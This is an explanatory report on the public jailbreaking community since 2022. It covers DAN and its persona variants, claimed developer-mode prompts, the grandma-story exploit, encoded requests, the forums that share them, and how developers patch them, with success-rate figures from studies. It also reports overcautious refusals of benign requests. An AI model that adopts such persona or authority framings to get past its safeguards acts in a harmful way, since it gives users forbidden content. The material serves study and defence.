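# The public jailbreaking community and the cycle of patches and new jailbreaks

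## What a jailbreak is and how a developer patches one

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce content its developer trained or configured it to withhold. The usual targets are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Users began jailbreaking it almost at once, and within a month someone had posted a long, reusable prompt on Reddit, according to Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots*. OpenAI and its competitors responded with patches, which are changes a developer makes to stop a known jailbreak. Hobbyists then wrote new prompts to get around the patches, and the cycle has continued since. Some observers see the hobbyists as unpaid testers who find weaknesses before criminals do, some see them as the criminals' suppliers, and others think refusals were the wrong safeguard to begin with. Much of this disagreement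 depends on what a patch can fix.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A developer first trains a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing. At that stage, the model will continue a dangerous document as readily as a harmless one. The developer later teaches it to refuse through refusal training, by rewarding it for answering acceptable requests and declining forbidden ones.

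The older form of this training taught the model to look at the user's prompt and either comply in full or decline, according to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*. This works well enough for plainly harmful requests but badly for "dual-use" ones, where the same information serves good and bad ends. OpenAI's example is a technical question about igniting fireworks, which could come from a display organiser or from someone building a bomb. Its refusal-trained model o3 treated the question as innocent and answered it in full. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the training on whether the answer was safe rather than whether the request looked harmful. Training penalised answers that broke OpenAI's policies, with larger penalties for worse breaches, and rewarded the remaining answers for being helpful. GPT-5 still gave some unsafe answers, but they were less severe than o3's. The change matters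 for jailbreaks because users completely control how a prompt looks, and the older training made the model's decision depend on that.

Researchers only partly understand what such training does inside a model. Earlier work had found that refusal depends on a direction in the model's internal activity (the long lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text). *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in the same form, then compared the pairs inside models from three families, with and without role-play wording. Under role-play, the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request itself but weakened at the point where the answer begins. Reversing selected internal changes brought refusals back, which is decent evidence that this weakening causes the models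 to comply.

Other jailbreaks work differently. *HARC* (2026) compares three attacks. One suppresses the refusal signal but leaves the harm signal intact, another hides the harm, and the third suppresses both signals, so that the model represents the request much like a harmless one. In two of the three, the refusal signal returns after the model has started answering, too late to change the answer.

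The standard explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), which proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives. A developer trains a model to follow instructions and also to withhold certain things, and a prompt can set the first aim against the second. The second cause is mismatched generalisation. The model learned from a far wider range of text than its safety training covered, so it can understand a request in a form it was never trained to refuse. Both ideas are plausible and fit many known attacks, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are not sufficiently understood. Developers often have to patch a jailbreak without fully understanding why it works.

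### Jailbreaks, injections and altered models

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, as Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* notes. Prompt injection hides hostile instructions in material that the model reads on someone's behalf. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV, and the model follows it. The recruiter, who is the user, is the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is normally the attacker, and the target is the model's own restrictions. Real Python's *jailbreak* entry also distinguishes the two by what the attack targets rather than how it arrives.

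Altering an open-weight model differs from jailbreaking, which leaves a model's parameters unchanged. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and retrain it until it no longer refuses. This takes no clever prompt, and the developer can't patch the altered copy because it runs on someone else's machine. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer's complaint about the restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models, argues that criminals simply use these altered models.

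Most jailbreaks that circulate have two parts, which *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls the exploit and the payload. The exploit is the reusable wording, and the payload is the forbidden request. A jailbreak is universal if its wording works with a wide range of payloads, and narrow if it works for only one request or kind of request. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks seen in public so far are universal, which fits the incentives, since nobody can reuse a narrow one for other kinds of request.

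Developers use "universal" a little more loosely. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) applies it to a jailbreak that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, such as offensive hacking, rather than every forbidden request. The size of that class matters a good deal when a company reports that nobody has found a universal jailbreak.

### Four kinds of patch

**Retraining the model** changes the model itself. The developer adds examples of the jailbreak to the safety training and teaches the model to decline them. The training also needs plenty of harmless prompts, so that the model does not learn to decline those too. Piet and colleagues describe retraining a frontier model as so expensive and time-consuming that the safety training in deployed models often lags the newest jailbreaks by months or more. A change that stops one jailbreak may also disturb unrelated behaviour, because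 "it's all connected" inside these networks, as Furong Huang, whose laboratory at the University of Maryland built an automated jailbreaking tool, told Science News Explores. Typically, the model becomes too cautious. For example, a model that has learned to decline questions about killing may decline one about killing a mosquito.

**Changing the system instructions** is the quick option, since it requires no training of the model. The developer places these instructions around a conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and changing them adds a little text to process with each request. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar method, in which a language model wrote additional text to neutralise each known attack and the system appended it to users' prompts. Attacks succeeded less often, though the best method in the study reduced them further, and refusals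 of ordinary questions rose somewhat. A language model enforces no boundary between instructions and the rest of its input, a weakness David C identifies in prompt injection, so the developer's new rule reaches the model as more text alongside whatever the user writes to counter it. A rule broad enough to cover the next variant of an attack will also block some innocent requests.

**Adding or retraining a classifier** can block a jailbreak without changing the main model. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers can update one much more often than the main model. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic took about two weeks to review the report and train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in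 over 99% of cases. The new classifier also produced more false positives, blocking harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Some of those false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary yields nothing dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon technique was a minor jailbreak of this kind. A wider margin gives more protection but also blocks more ordinary work. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff narrowed the block over several weeks. They rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught the dangerous material. The number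 of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Refining the block took much longer than putting it in place, and the update arrived in August, about two months after launch.

The remedy can also be slow for users whose harmless requests are blocked. The engineer techtipsy was using Claude to fix a security fault in a product they worked on when it stopped partway through. To get an exemption, techtipsy would have had to wait several business days, provide an identity document, and give up special terms on data retention. Anthropic's July 2026 description of the same family of safeguards lists secure coding and the repair of known faults as benign, so a block of that sort is probably an error by the company's own standard.

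A developer can also use a filter that looks for fixed patterns of words, which needs fewer resources than the classifier. In tests by Peng and colleagues, such filters did well against attacks resembling the examples, but their performance fell more on new variants than a retrained classifier's did, as one would expect given how many ways a sentence can be rephrased. A developer can also gain time by keeping a safeguard secret. Fable 5 at first had hidden safeguards on requests about developing frontier language models. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it, whereas it could ship a hidden one quickly and aim it narrowly. The company then called this the wrong trade-off and said it would make the blocks visible.

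**Monitoring and banning accounts** happens after the fact, when the developer searches its logs for signs of misuse and closes the accounts responsible. Because nobody is waiting for a reply, the developer can use checks that are too slow or expensive to run during a conversation, including human review. It can also look for unknown jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that takes a suspicious prompt, separates the wording from the payload, attaches the wording to other known harmful requests, and checks whether the model answers them. If it does, the wording is a working jailbreak and an analyst should look at it. This takes several extra runs of the model for every suspect prompt, and the developer has to store and inspect users' conversations.

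A developer can ban a user as soon as it is confident in the case against them, but the ban doesn't fix the weakness, so the same prompt still works from another account. A mistaken ban is also a severe false positive, because it blocks every harmless request that person would have made.

### Why a patch usually lowers a rate

A patch in ordinary software is more definite than a patch for a jailbreak. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's systems so that others can fix them. An AI video service used an outdated component with a known flaw, which let an attacker reach internal resources through a malicious file. The service updated the component to a secure version and isolated it from the network. The team could identify the fault, locate it and explain why the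 new version lacked it.

SQL injection is an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C writes that the right kind of query prevents it, because the database can then never interpret the input as an instruction. He sees no equivalent fix for language models, which only predict the next piece of text, and advises developers to reduce the likelihood or the impact of an attack. He is writing about prompt injection, but the same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, where the rule and the attempt to defeat it also reach the model in a single stream of text.

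CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the difference arises because data shapes a machine-learning model, while a programmer's logic shapes conventional software. This makes the model's flaws harder to identify precisely. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a tester with a working jailbreak still does not know how often the prompt will succeed, why it succeeded, or which other prompts would do the same, and that people may disagree about what counts as harm. They conclude that safety training makes jailbreaks harder but "by no means impossible", and that developers should aim to make attacks require more resources through repeated rounds of breaking and fixing.

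Patches are still useful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, though researchers keep finding new ones. Anthropic also allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and "will take a long time to patch". An early public example of a partial fix followed an attack that made ChatGPT's output break down. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed and forbade it in the terms of use.

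How much a patch helps depends on how many times an attacker can try. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds in 40% of attempts and a patch cuts that to 1%. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is then 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, that chance rises to about 95%.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the chance of at least one success in K attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is each attempt's chance of success. They caution that this chance differs between requests. If the average is 1% because one request in a hundred always gets through and the other ninety-nine never do, repetition gains the attacker nothing. In their experiments on Meta's Llama 2 models, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% under most settings, while the chance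 of at least one success in 49 attempts rose under settings that gave more requests a small chance of success. Readers of an announcement that a patch blocks 99% of attempts therefore can't tell whether the remaining 1% is spread across many requests or concentrated in a few, which affects how much repetition helps an attacker.

Real attempts are not independent either, because people learn from their failures. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) reports a public challenge against one classifier-guarded model in which participants found six viable attacks in over 3,000 attempts, a rate of roughly 0.2% for people searching for an attack. Someone who copied one of the six might have succeeded far more often, at least until the researchers used those attacks to improve the classifier.

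In the invented example, the patch still raises the average number of attempts needed for a success from two or three to a hundred, and a developer who monitors its logs can see the failed attempts. But if the hundredth attempt turns up wording that works reliably and the attacker posts it, nobody else has to repeat the search.

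## Where jailbreaks have been shared since 2022, and by whom

The first jailbreak that large numbers of people copied was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The Reddit user walkerspider, a college student studying electrical engineering, posted it in December 2022. The prompt has ChatGPT play a persona that ignores OpenAI's rules. Getahun reported in *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023) that the student got the idea while scrolling through r/ChatGPT, the largest Reddit forum about the chatbot, where other users were making deliberately "evil" versions of it. He wanted a neutral version because he thought the restrictions also blocked things that OpenAI probably should have allowed. Testing the wording took him about an hour and a half.

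By February 2023, dozens of Reddit users were building their own versions of DAN. David Blunk, who wrote the third version, said there was a "fun side" to breaking the rules. The user SessionGloomy, who wrote a later one, wanted to see whether it would get past the filters and whether the post would be more popular than other DAN makers' posts. The DAN makers Getahun spoke to generally agreed that ChatGPT should have some filters, but complained that OpenAI had made them too strict.

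DAN soon dominated discussion of jailbreaks on Reddit. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) counted five terms, including "prompt injection" and the names of two personas, in 56,409 posts from r/ChatGPT and 9,815 from r/OpenAI, all collected in March 2023. Most of the matches concerned DAN. Posters also preferred the word "jailbreak" to "prompt injection". They had borrowed it from iPhone owners, who had been breaking Apple's restrictions since the late 2000s to run unapproved software. According to *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026), chatbot hobbyists also claim the ideals of iPhone jailbreaking, above all freeing a technology from its manufacturer.

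### The first year in numbers

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest record of this period. The researchers gathered prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on three subreddits, six Discord servers (chat communities that people join through an invitation link) and three websites, and added two published datasets. Of the 15,140 prompts collected, 1,405, or about 9%, were jailbreaks. The researchers mostly relied on users' own labels to identify them, then had three people check a random sample of 400 prompts. The three agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

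Reddit supplied 425 of the jailbreaks, Discord 469 and the websites 509. The largest Reddit source was r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which reached 12,800 members in its first six months. The researchers took 225 jailbreaks from its 1,602 posts and only 176 from the 163,549 posts on r/ChatGPT. Some of the Discord servers were general groups for people interested in prompts. The names of others revealed little about their content. All 61 prompts from a server called Spreadsheet Warriors, for example, were jailbreaks. Among the websites, FlowGPT, where people publish and tag prompts of every kind, supplied 405, and Jailbreak Chat, a site only for jailbreaks, supplied 79.

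These figures probably understate the activity. The researchers found their Discord servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and inspecting the 20 largest results, so they would have missed any unlisted group. They did not collect directly from Twitter (now X), where much of the early sharing took place. They also missed walkerspider's original DAN post, as their earliest copy dates from 8 January 2023, some weeks later.

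The 1,405 prompts came from 803 user accounts. Most of the accounts (632, or 79%) shared only one jailbreak, which suggests to Shen and colleagues that most contributors were amateurs. Another 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. If none of those jailbreaks were duplicates, those 28 accounts, about 3.5% of the total, produced nearly a fifth of the collection. The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

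The study also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similarly worded prompts rather than groups of people. The researchers grouped prompts by how many characters they would have to change to turn one into another. About nine in ten clusters were small, averaging two accounts, two sites or servers and 42 days of activity. The 11 largest averaged 24 accounts, seven sites or servers and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share and vary the prompts that work, while the rest soon disappear. That is plausible, though a prompt may also spread because it is funny or because its author is well known.

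Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together carried between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks, but from September the websites carried more than three-quarters. Shen and colleagues attribute the change to sites such as FlowGPT, where users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model as a ready-made service. Visitors no longer had to copy a jailbreak, and Reddit and Discord became places to advertise these services.

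Prompts that began on Discord took longer to spread, at least partly by design. One large cluster took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In the comments around it, the researchers found members asking one another not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. So some groups tried to protect working jailbreaks from patches, while others posted theirs where OpenAI's staff could read them.

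Shen and colleagues also tested how well the prompts worked. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI forbade, then put each question to six models five times with each of 55 prompts from the 11 largest clusters. On GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that yield the forbidden content) was 69%, and the best prompt came close to 100%. But GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, partly because it would readily discuss several of the categories, such as legal opinions and political lobbying. The jailbreaks' effect is clearer on the questions about illegal activity, where the rate rose from 5% without a jailbreak to 52% with an average one and 100% with the best.

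Five of the prompts succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. But the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November 2023 cut the large clusters' average success rate to 10% and the best prompt's success rate to 48%. It refused even to answer a sum such as 1 + 1 when the researchers attached it to the old prompts, which suggests that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the wording around the request. Automatically rewording the best prompt raised its success rate again, to as much as 86%.

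The obscure prompts remained slightly more effective. Shen and colleagues sampled 129 prompts from the smaller clusters, and three of them, two from Discord, still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version. Three prompts are too few to prove that obscurity protected them, but the result is consistent with what the secretive Discord members believed.

Discord held a similar place in a later comparison. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that 42.9% of jailbreaks appeared on Discord before anywhere else, and that those from Discord succeeded in 2.8% of tests, against 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The paper attributes Discord's lead to its fast conversation and light moderation. The differences in success rate are small, though, and prompts from all three sites rarely worked. These rates can't be compared directly with the 2023 figures, which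 came from different models and tests.

### Pliny, BASI and launch-day jailbreaks

By 2024, the pseudonymous Pliny the Prompter, also called Pliny the Liberator, was a well-known jailbreaker on X. Pliny posts jailbreaks for new models very soon after release. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. Pliny posted a working jailbreak at 2:29 that afternoon, according to VentureBeat (2024). With it, the model would write explicit lyrics and try to diagnose patients from X-ray images.

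Launch-day "jailbreak alerts" of this kind made Pliny well known, but the practice is older. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) notes that people were already publishing the failures of each major company's new language model within hours of its release. Pliny's contribution was to do this consistently, under one name, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

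Pliny also started BASI, a Discord server for jailbreakers. VentureBeat dates it to May 2023, but in the same article Pliny, interviewed in 2024 after the GPT-4o launch, says they began jailbreaking "about 9 months ago", or around August 2023. Either the server started a few months later than VentureBeat says or Pliny's estimate was rough. The first members were Pliny and a handful of friends from Twitter, who set each other red-teaming games and challenges to extract the hidden instructions of custom chatbots. The stated aims later grew to include teaching newcomers, advancing research and, in Pliny's words, bringing about a benevolent superintelligence.

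Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, an undated page for a podcast with Pliny and BASI's co-founder, John V, says the BASI Discord server has 40,000 members. That figure is promotional, and Discord's count includes people who joined once and never posted. The pair also lead BT6, a group of 28 people whom they vet for skill and integrity. BT6 members call themselves white-hat hackers, meaning they break systems to get them fixed. They insist on publishing their data, and the pair say they have turned down work for businesses.

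The same commitment to openness led Pliny to publish Libertas, a collection of prompt templates. The Discord groups, by contrast, begged members to keep quiet. Anyone can copy the templates, including developers who want examples for a classifier. Latent Space repeats a claim that a decorative divider from Pliny's prompts has become so embedded in models' training that it now appears in WhatsApp messages without anyone asking for it. This is only an anecdote, but text that people copy across the public web can plausibly end up in training data.

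Pliny's case shows how close the hobby is to paid work. Pliny told VentureBeat that they made a living from contracts, including some red-teaming. They also said that AI companies had contacted them and were "quite impressed", and that no provider had ever banned them, though they had received several warnings.

### Who takes part, and why

The best evidence on the early participants comes from Inie and colleagues, who interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023. They first approached the people most active in online discussions, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included professors, machine-learning engineers, a penetration tester, a game designer, an artist, several students and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked for Microsoft or Google. One participant guessed that "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter" were really active.

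The hobby had no settled name yet. When asked what they called it, six participants said prompt engineering, four said red teaming and two said jailbreaking. Others preferred alchemy or spellcasting, and one said the magical terms were a useful reminder that they did not understand what they were doing.

More than half of the 28 participants in Inie and colleagues' study did it for fun. Many were also curious, and one described spending an hour or two on a question they had never meant to pursue. Another turned it into a game for friends and family, with goals such as getting a chatbot to explain how to raise the dead. Status mattered too. One participant mentioned a post, seen by about 100,000 people, in which ChatGPT rewrote a pop song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. SessionGloomy described much the same pleasures to Getahun, and Metz (2023) compares jailbreaking to gaming in the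 headline *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*.

Many participants also gave a more serious reason. They worried about what would happen if nobody tested these systems in public. One wanted to show that the safeguards would fail against a clever opponent, so that nobody, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would believe the company had its models under control. A few had professional reasons. Some already worked on companies' red teams, and one hoped the hobby would lead to a job. The professionals learned from the amateurs. A member of one formal team described abandoning an academic framework for "what literally every Twitter user has been doing" over the previous six months.

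Inie and colleagues conclude that the activity is non-malicious. This fairly describes the people they interviewed, but their method was very unlikely to produce another answer. They recruited people who shared their work openly, included the absence of malice in their definition of red-teaming, and acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. The interviews provide little evidence about people who read the prompts but never posted.

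Those readers matter because a small number of people seem to develop jailbreak prompts and a much larger number borrow them. Shen and colleagues identified 28 persistent accounts. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), researchers watched people try to jailbreak models, and 41 of the 43 participants in the expert groups imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree. Some novices arrived at similar strategies on their own.

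In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), they report that slightly over a quarter said they had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had deliberately refused to give. About 36% of the adults in the researchers' wider sample used chatbots weekly, so the people who had tried this make up roughly one UK adult in ten.

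Very few of these people can have belonged to a group like BASI, because Grosse and Ebert counted any attempt to get past a refusal, which would include rewording the request. One respondent had been writing a book with a chatbot that refused a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misread a harmless request. The researchers wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most cases better than "jailbreaking". Their numbers are still useful because they come from ordinary users. Entertainment, testing the limits and wanting a particular piece of information were about equally common motives, so the playfulness of the early enthusiasts explains only some of the attempts.

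Men are over-represented in both studies. Of Inie and colleagues' 28 interviewees, 24 were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to talk. In the UK survey, women made up 42% of regular chatbot users but 26% of those who had tried to get past a refusal. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although gender did not predict jailbreaking once the researchers accounted for other characteristics.

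Adult fiction appears to be another motive, though neither study asked about it directly. The two newest of Shen and colleagues' large clusters appeared only on FlowGPT. The most characteristic words include "explicit" in one and "player" and "RPG" in the other, which suggests sexual and game-like role-play. Ackles and Whitson examine a more recent, widely discussed jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude models that casts the model as a writer of erotica who is in love with the user. The post advertising it, however, showed Claude Opus 4.6 producing malware and instructions for making drugs and weapons, as well as pornography, some of it depicting rape or public figures. If a jailbreak written for fiction has universal wording, other people can use it for different requests.

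Many hobbyists also resent being restricted at all. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something", Pliny told VentureBeat, describing each jailbreak as both liberating the AI and beating a company's researchers. Ackles and Whitson object to the talk of liberation. An iPhone jailbreak gives the owner access to the device beneath Apple's restrictions, but they argue that a persona prompt gives the trained model another identity, chosen by the user, rather than uncovering a true model underneath. Their argument is persuasive for persona prompts, but it doesn't settle whether the restrictions are too tight, which was the DAN makers' original complaint.

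### Reddit's ban and X's new terms

In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had over 229,000 users by then, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb. That was about 18 times its membership after six months in 2023. Reddit said the subreddit had broken its Rule 8, and users reported that there had been no warning. Rule 8 usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit, but the subreddit's users were attacking ChatGPT. Some users guessed that Reddit was protecting its agreements to sell data to companies such as OpenAI, but they offered no evidence.

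X changed its terms of service at almost the same time. The new terms, which took effect on 15 January 2026, list bypassing the platform's controls as misuse, including through jailbreaking and prompt injection. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* found no such wording in the 2024 terms. X's own summary for users, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), mentions only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services". Pliny spotted the clause and publicised it.

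The clause may be narrower than the reaction to it implied. X runs its own chatbot, Grok, and the wording CryptoSlate quotes is about attempts to get around X's controls. A user who jailbreaks Grok clearly risks losing their account, but it is much less clear whether someone who posts a jailbreak for ChatGPT does too.

PiunikaWeb saw "what looks like a coordinated effort" by the major platforms and added that GitHub was removing repositories, without naming any. The timing is suggestive, but it is the only evidence of coordination given, and Reddit's later conduct suggests there was no general purge. Reddit was still hosting jailbreakers nearly a year after the ban, though they were targeting another company's models. Ackles and Whitson, writing in November 2026, describe r/ClaudeAIJailbreak as an active subreddit with 37,000 weekly visitors. It received only 148 contributions a week, or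 one for every 250 visitors, so most people evidently came to read.

Other users left Reddit. PiunikaWeb reported that Discord servers were filling up with people from the banned subreddit and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single company can take them down. These moves may make the developers' work harder, because anyone could read r/ChatGPTJailbreak, including the staff who write patches, while the Discord groups of 2023 kept some prompts off the public web for months.

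A ban also does little to remove a prompt that people have already copied. The person who wrote the erotica persona shares it on Reddit, on GitHub and through a personal website. If Reddit closed r/ClaudeAIJailbreak, he would lose readers but could still publish on the other two.

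## The main jailbreak families and the patches that followed

Most of the prompts that spread through these forums fall into a few jailbreak families, groups of jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness. Patches are harder to trace than the families because companies seldom announce that they have stopped a particular jailbreak. Users usually infer a patch when a prompt stops working, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts, and a prompt that still works can fail by chance.

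### Personas and claimed authority

DAN and its descendants give the chatbot a persona that would not refuse requests, and a chatbot trained to follow instructions will try to stay in character. Hobbyists discovered this themselves, and by early 2023 they were numbering their versions. According to Vice, DAN 5.0 appeared on Reddit on 4 February 2023, and DAN 6.0 and a prompt called SAM, for "Simple DAN", appeared on 7 February. Version 5.0 added a game in which the persona lost points for refusing. Its creator believed this worked through "fear", though a simpler explanation is that the game gave the model one more instruction to follow.

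Vice described an arms race in which OpenAI kept disabling each version of DAN, and its reporters thought the company had just added more filters. When they tried the persona, ChatGPT agreed to play DAN but still refused some requests in character. OpenAI declined to comment, so users and reporters have only inferred that it patched individual versions.

A March 2023 account of ChatGPT's development, which Willison quotes, reported that OpenAI had updated the chatbot several times since November. The company's researchers were using adversarial training, in which one chatbot attacks another and the successful attacks go into ChatGPT's training data. Some of those attacks may have resembled DAN, but the account does not link any update to a particular prompt.

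In February 2023 hobbyists also began telling ChatGPT that it was running in a developer mode where the usual rules did not apply. A chatbot has no independent way to check such a claim. The earliest example that Shen and colleagues collected dates from 8 February, and the group circulated until November. These prompts averaged 934 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 426 for DAN and its close variants, because their writers combined several tricks. The best of them succeeded in about 99% of tests on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

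Jailbreaks generally grew longer during 2023. Their length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updates, which suggests hobbyists responded by adding text. But Shen and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a prompt's length and its success, so some of the extra text probably had no effect.

OpenAI kept dated versions of GPT-3.5 available, so the researchers could run the same prompts on each. The average success rate was 69% on the March version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version. If OpenAI patched these prompts that spring, the patch had almost no effect on the model itself, although the public chatbot may also have had filters outside the model.

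Without a jailbreak, all three versions answered about 41% of the test questions. A generally more cautious model would have answered fewer, which supports Shen and colleagues' inference that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard specifically against jailbreak prompts. Getting past this apparent safeguard typically took fewer than ten rewordings.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported that it responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. In April, Anthropic announced Claude v1.3 as "safer and less susceptible to adversarial attacks". Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt tested all three models for *Jailbroken*, using 32 harmful requests adapted from the two companies' red-teaming. They counted an attempt as a success if the model gave an on-topic answer, even an inaccurate one. The success rates below are for some of their 30 methods.

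| Kind of prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| A top-rated persona from Jailbreak Chat | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Claimed developer authority | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Encoded text | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one attack in the set | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, and Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. This is the clearest case from the period of a patch that worked against a whole family. As with the later change to GPT-3.5, the side effect was that Claude refused a harmless question when the researchers put it in a role-play prompt. Both models had apparently learned to react to the wording around the request, and neither result suggests that they had become better at telling whether the request itself was harmful.

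### Fiction and disguised text

Storytelling prompts ask for forbidden material as part of a story. Writing fiction is an ordinary use of a chatbot, and one trained to refuse every criminal plot would be useless to novelists. But instructions that work in a story also work outside it. In a well-known example, the "grandma exploit", users got chatbots to give bomb-making instructions in the form of a bedtime story (Fortune, 2023). This family also spread among hobbyists, many of whom, according to Fortune, showed off humorous or disturbing results on social media until companies banned them.

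Rumman Chowdhury, who was organising a public red-teaming event, called the process "kind of a scattershot approach". People found a flaw and it went viral on Twitter. Whether the company then fixed it depended on how bad it was or how influential the person who found it was.

For GPT-5, OpenAI switched from judging requests to judging answers, which addresses the weakness more directly. This should help against fiction, because a story containing working instructions is unsafe however innocent the request looks, but it did not end this family of jailbreaks. The erotica-writing persona that Ackles and Whitson examined in 2026, which targeted Anthropic's models, combines a character with a storytelling task.

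Some jailbreaks disguise a request by encoding it, replacing its most obvious words or translating it. A model that can still work out the meaning may answer, despite its safety training, because it doesn't recognise that it should refuse. The origin of this technique is hard to trace. *Jailbroken* credits one disguise to a tweet by the computer scientist Boaz Barak and another to an earlier paper, and variations of several attacks it tested appeared in public discussion.

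GPT-4 was more vulnerable to encoded requests than GPT-3.5, a weaker model. GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third. GPT-3.5 mostly could not understand them, and 91% of its responses were too unclear to count as either an answer or a refusal. Claude v1.3's resistance to role-play did not protect it from encoded requests.

Wei and colleagues sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing and withheld their strongest prompts. Both companies acknowledged the work, but their acknowledgements do not show what, if anything, they changed.

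### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues used these results to test their two proposed causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. For competing objectives, they point to the training method behind InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 was based. In simplified form, that training tries to maximise

reward − β × (distance from an earlier version of the model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text)

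where β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The reward covers following instructions as well as safety, and the other two terms preserve what the model learned before. Training therefore trades safety against other aims even when everything goes as planned. A jailbreak can exploit this by making refusal costly under those other aims. It might give an instruction that a refusal would break, or set up a text in which a refusal would be an unlikely continuation.

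The researchers tested this by changing one feature of a prompt at a time. In one test, the prompt set rules for the form of the answer that an ordinary refusal would break, and GPT-4 complied with 25% of the harmful requests. When they kept the same structure but reversed the rules, it complied with none. Evidently the instructions themselves mattered, not just the prompt's unusual length or shape.

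Mismatched generalisation explains why the encoded text worked. GPT-4 had learned to read it during its initial training, but its safety training had probably included few harmful requests in that form. As models gain abilities, they can understand requests in more forms, and developers have to extend the safety training to each one. Wei and colleagues therefore argued that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself. They also expected combinations of attacks to be especially hard to defend against because there are so many. Their best combination of simple attacks succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3.

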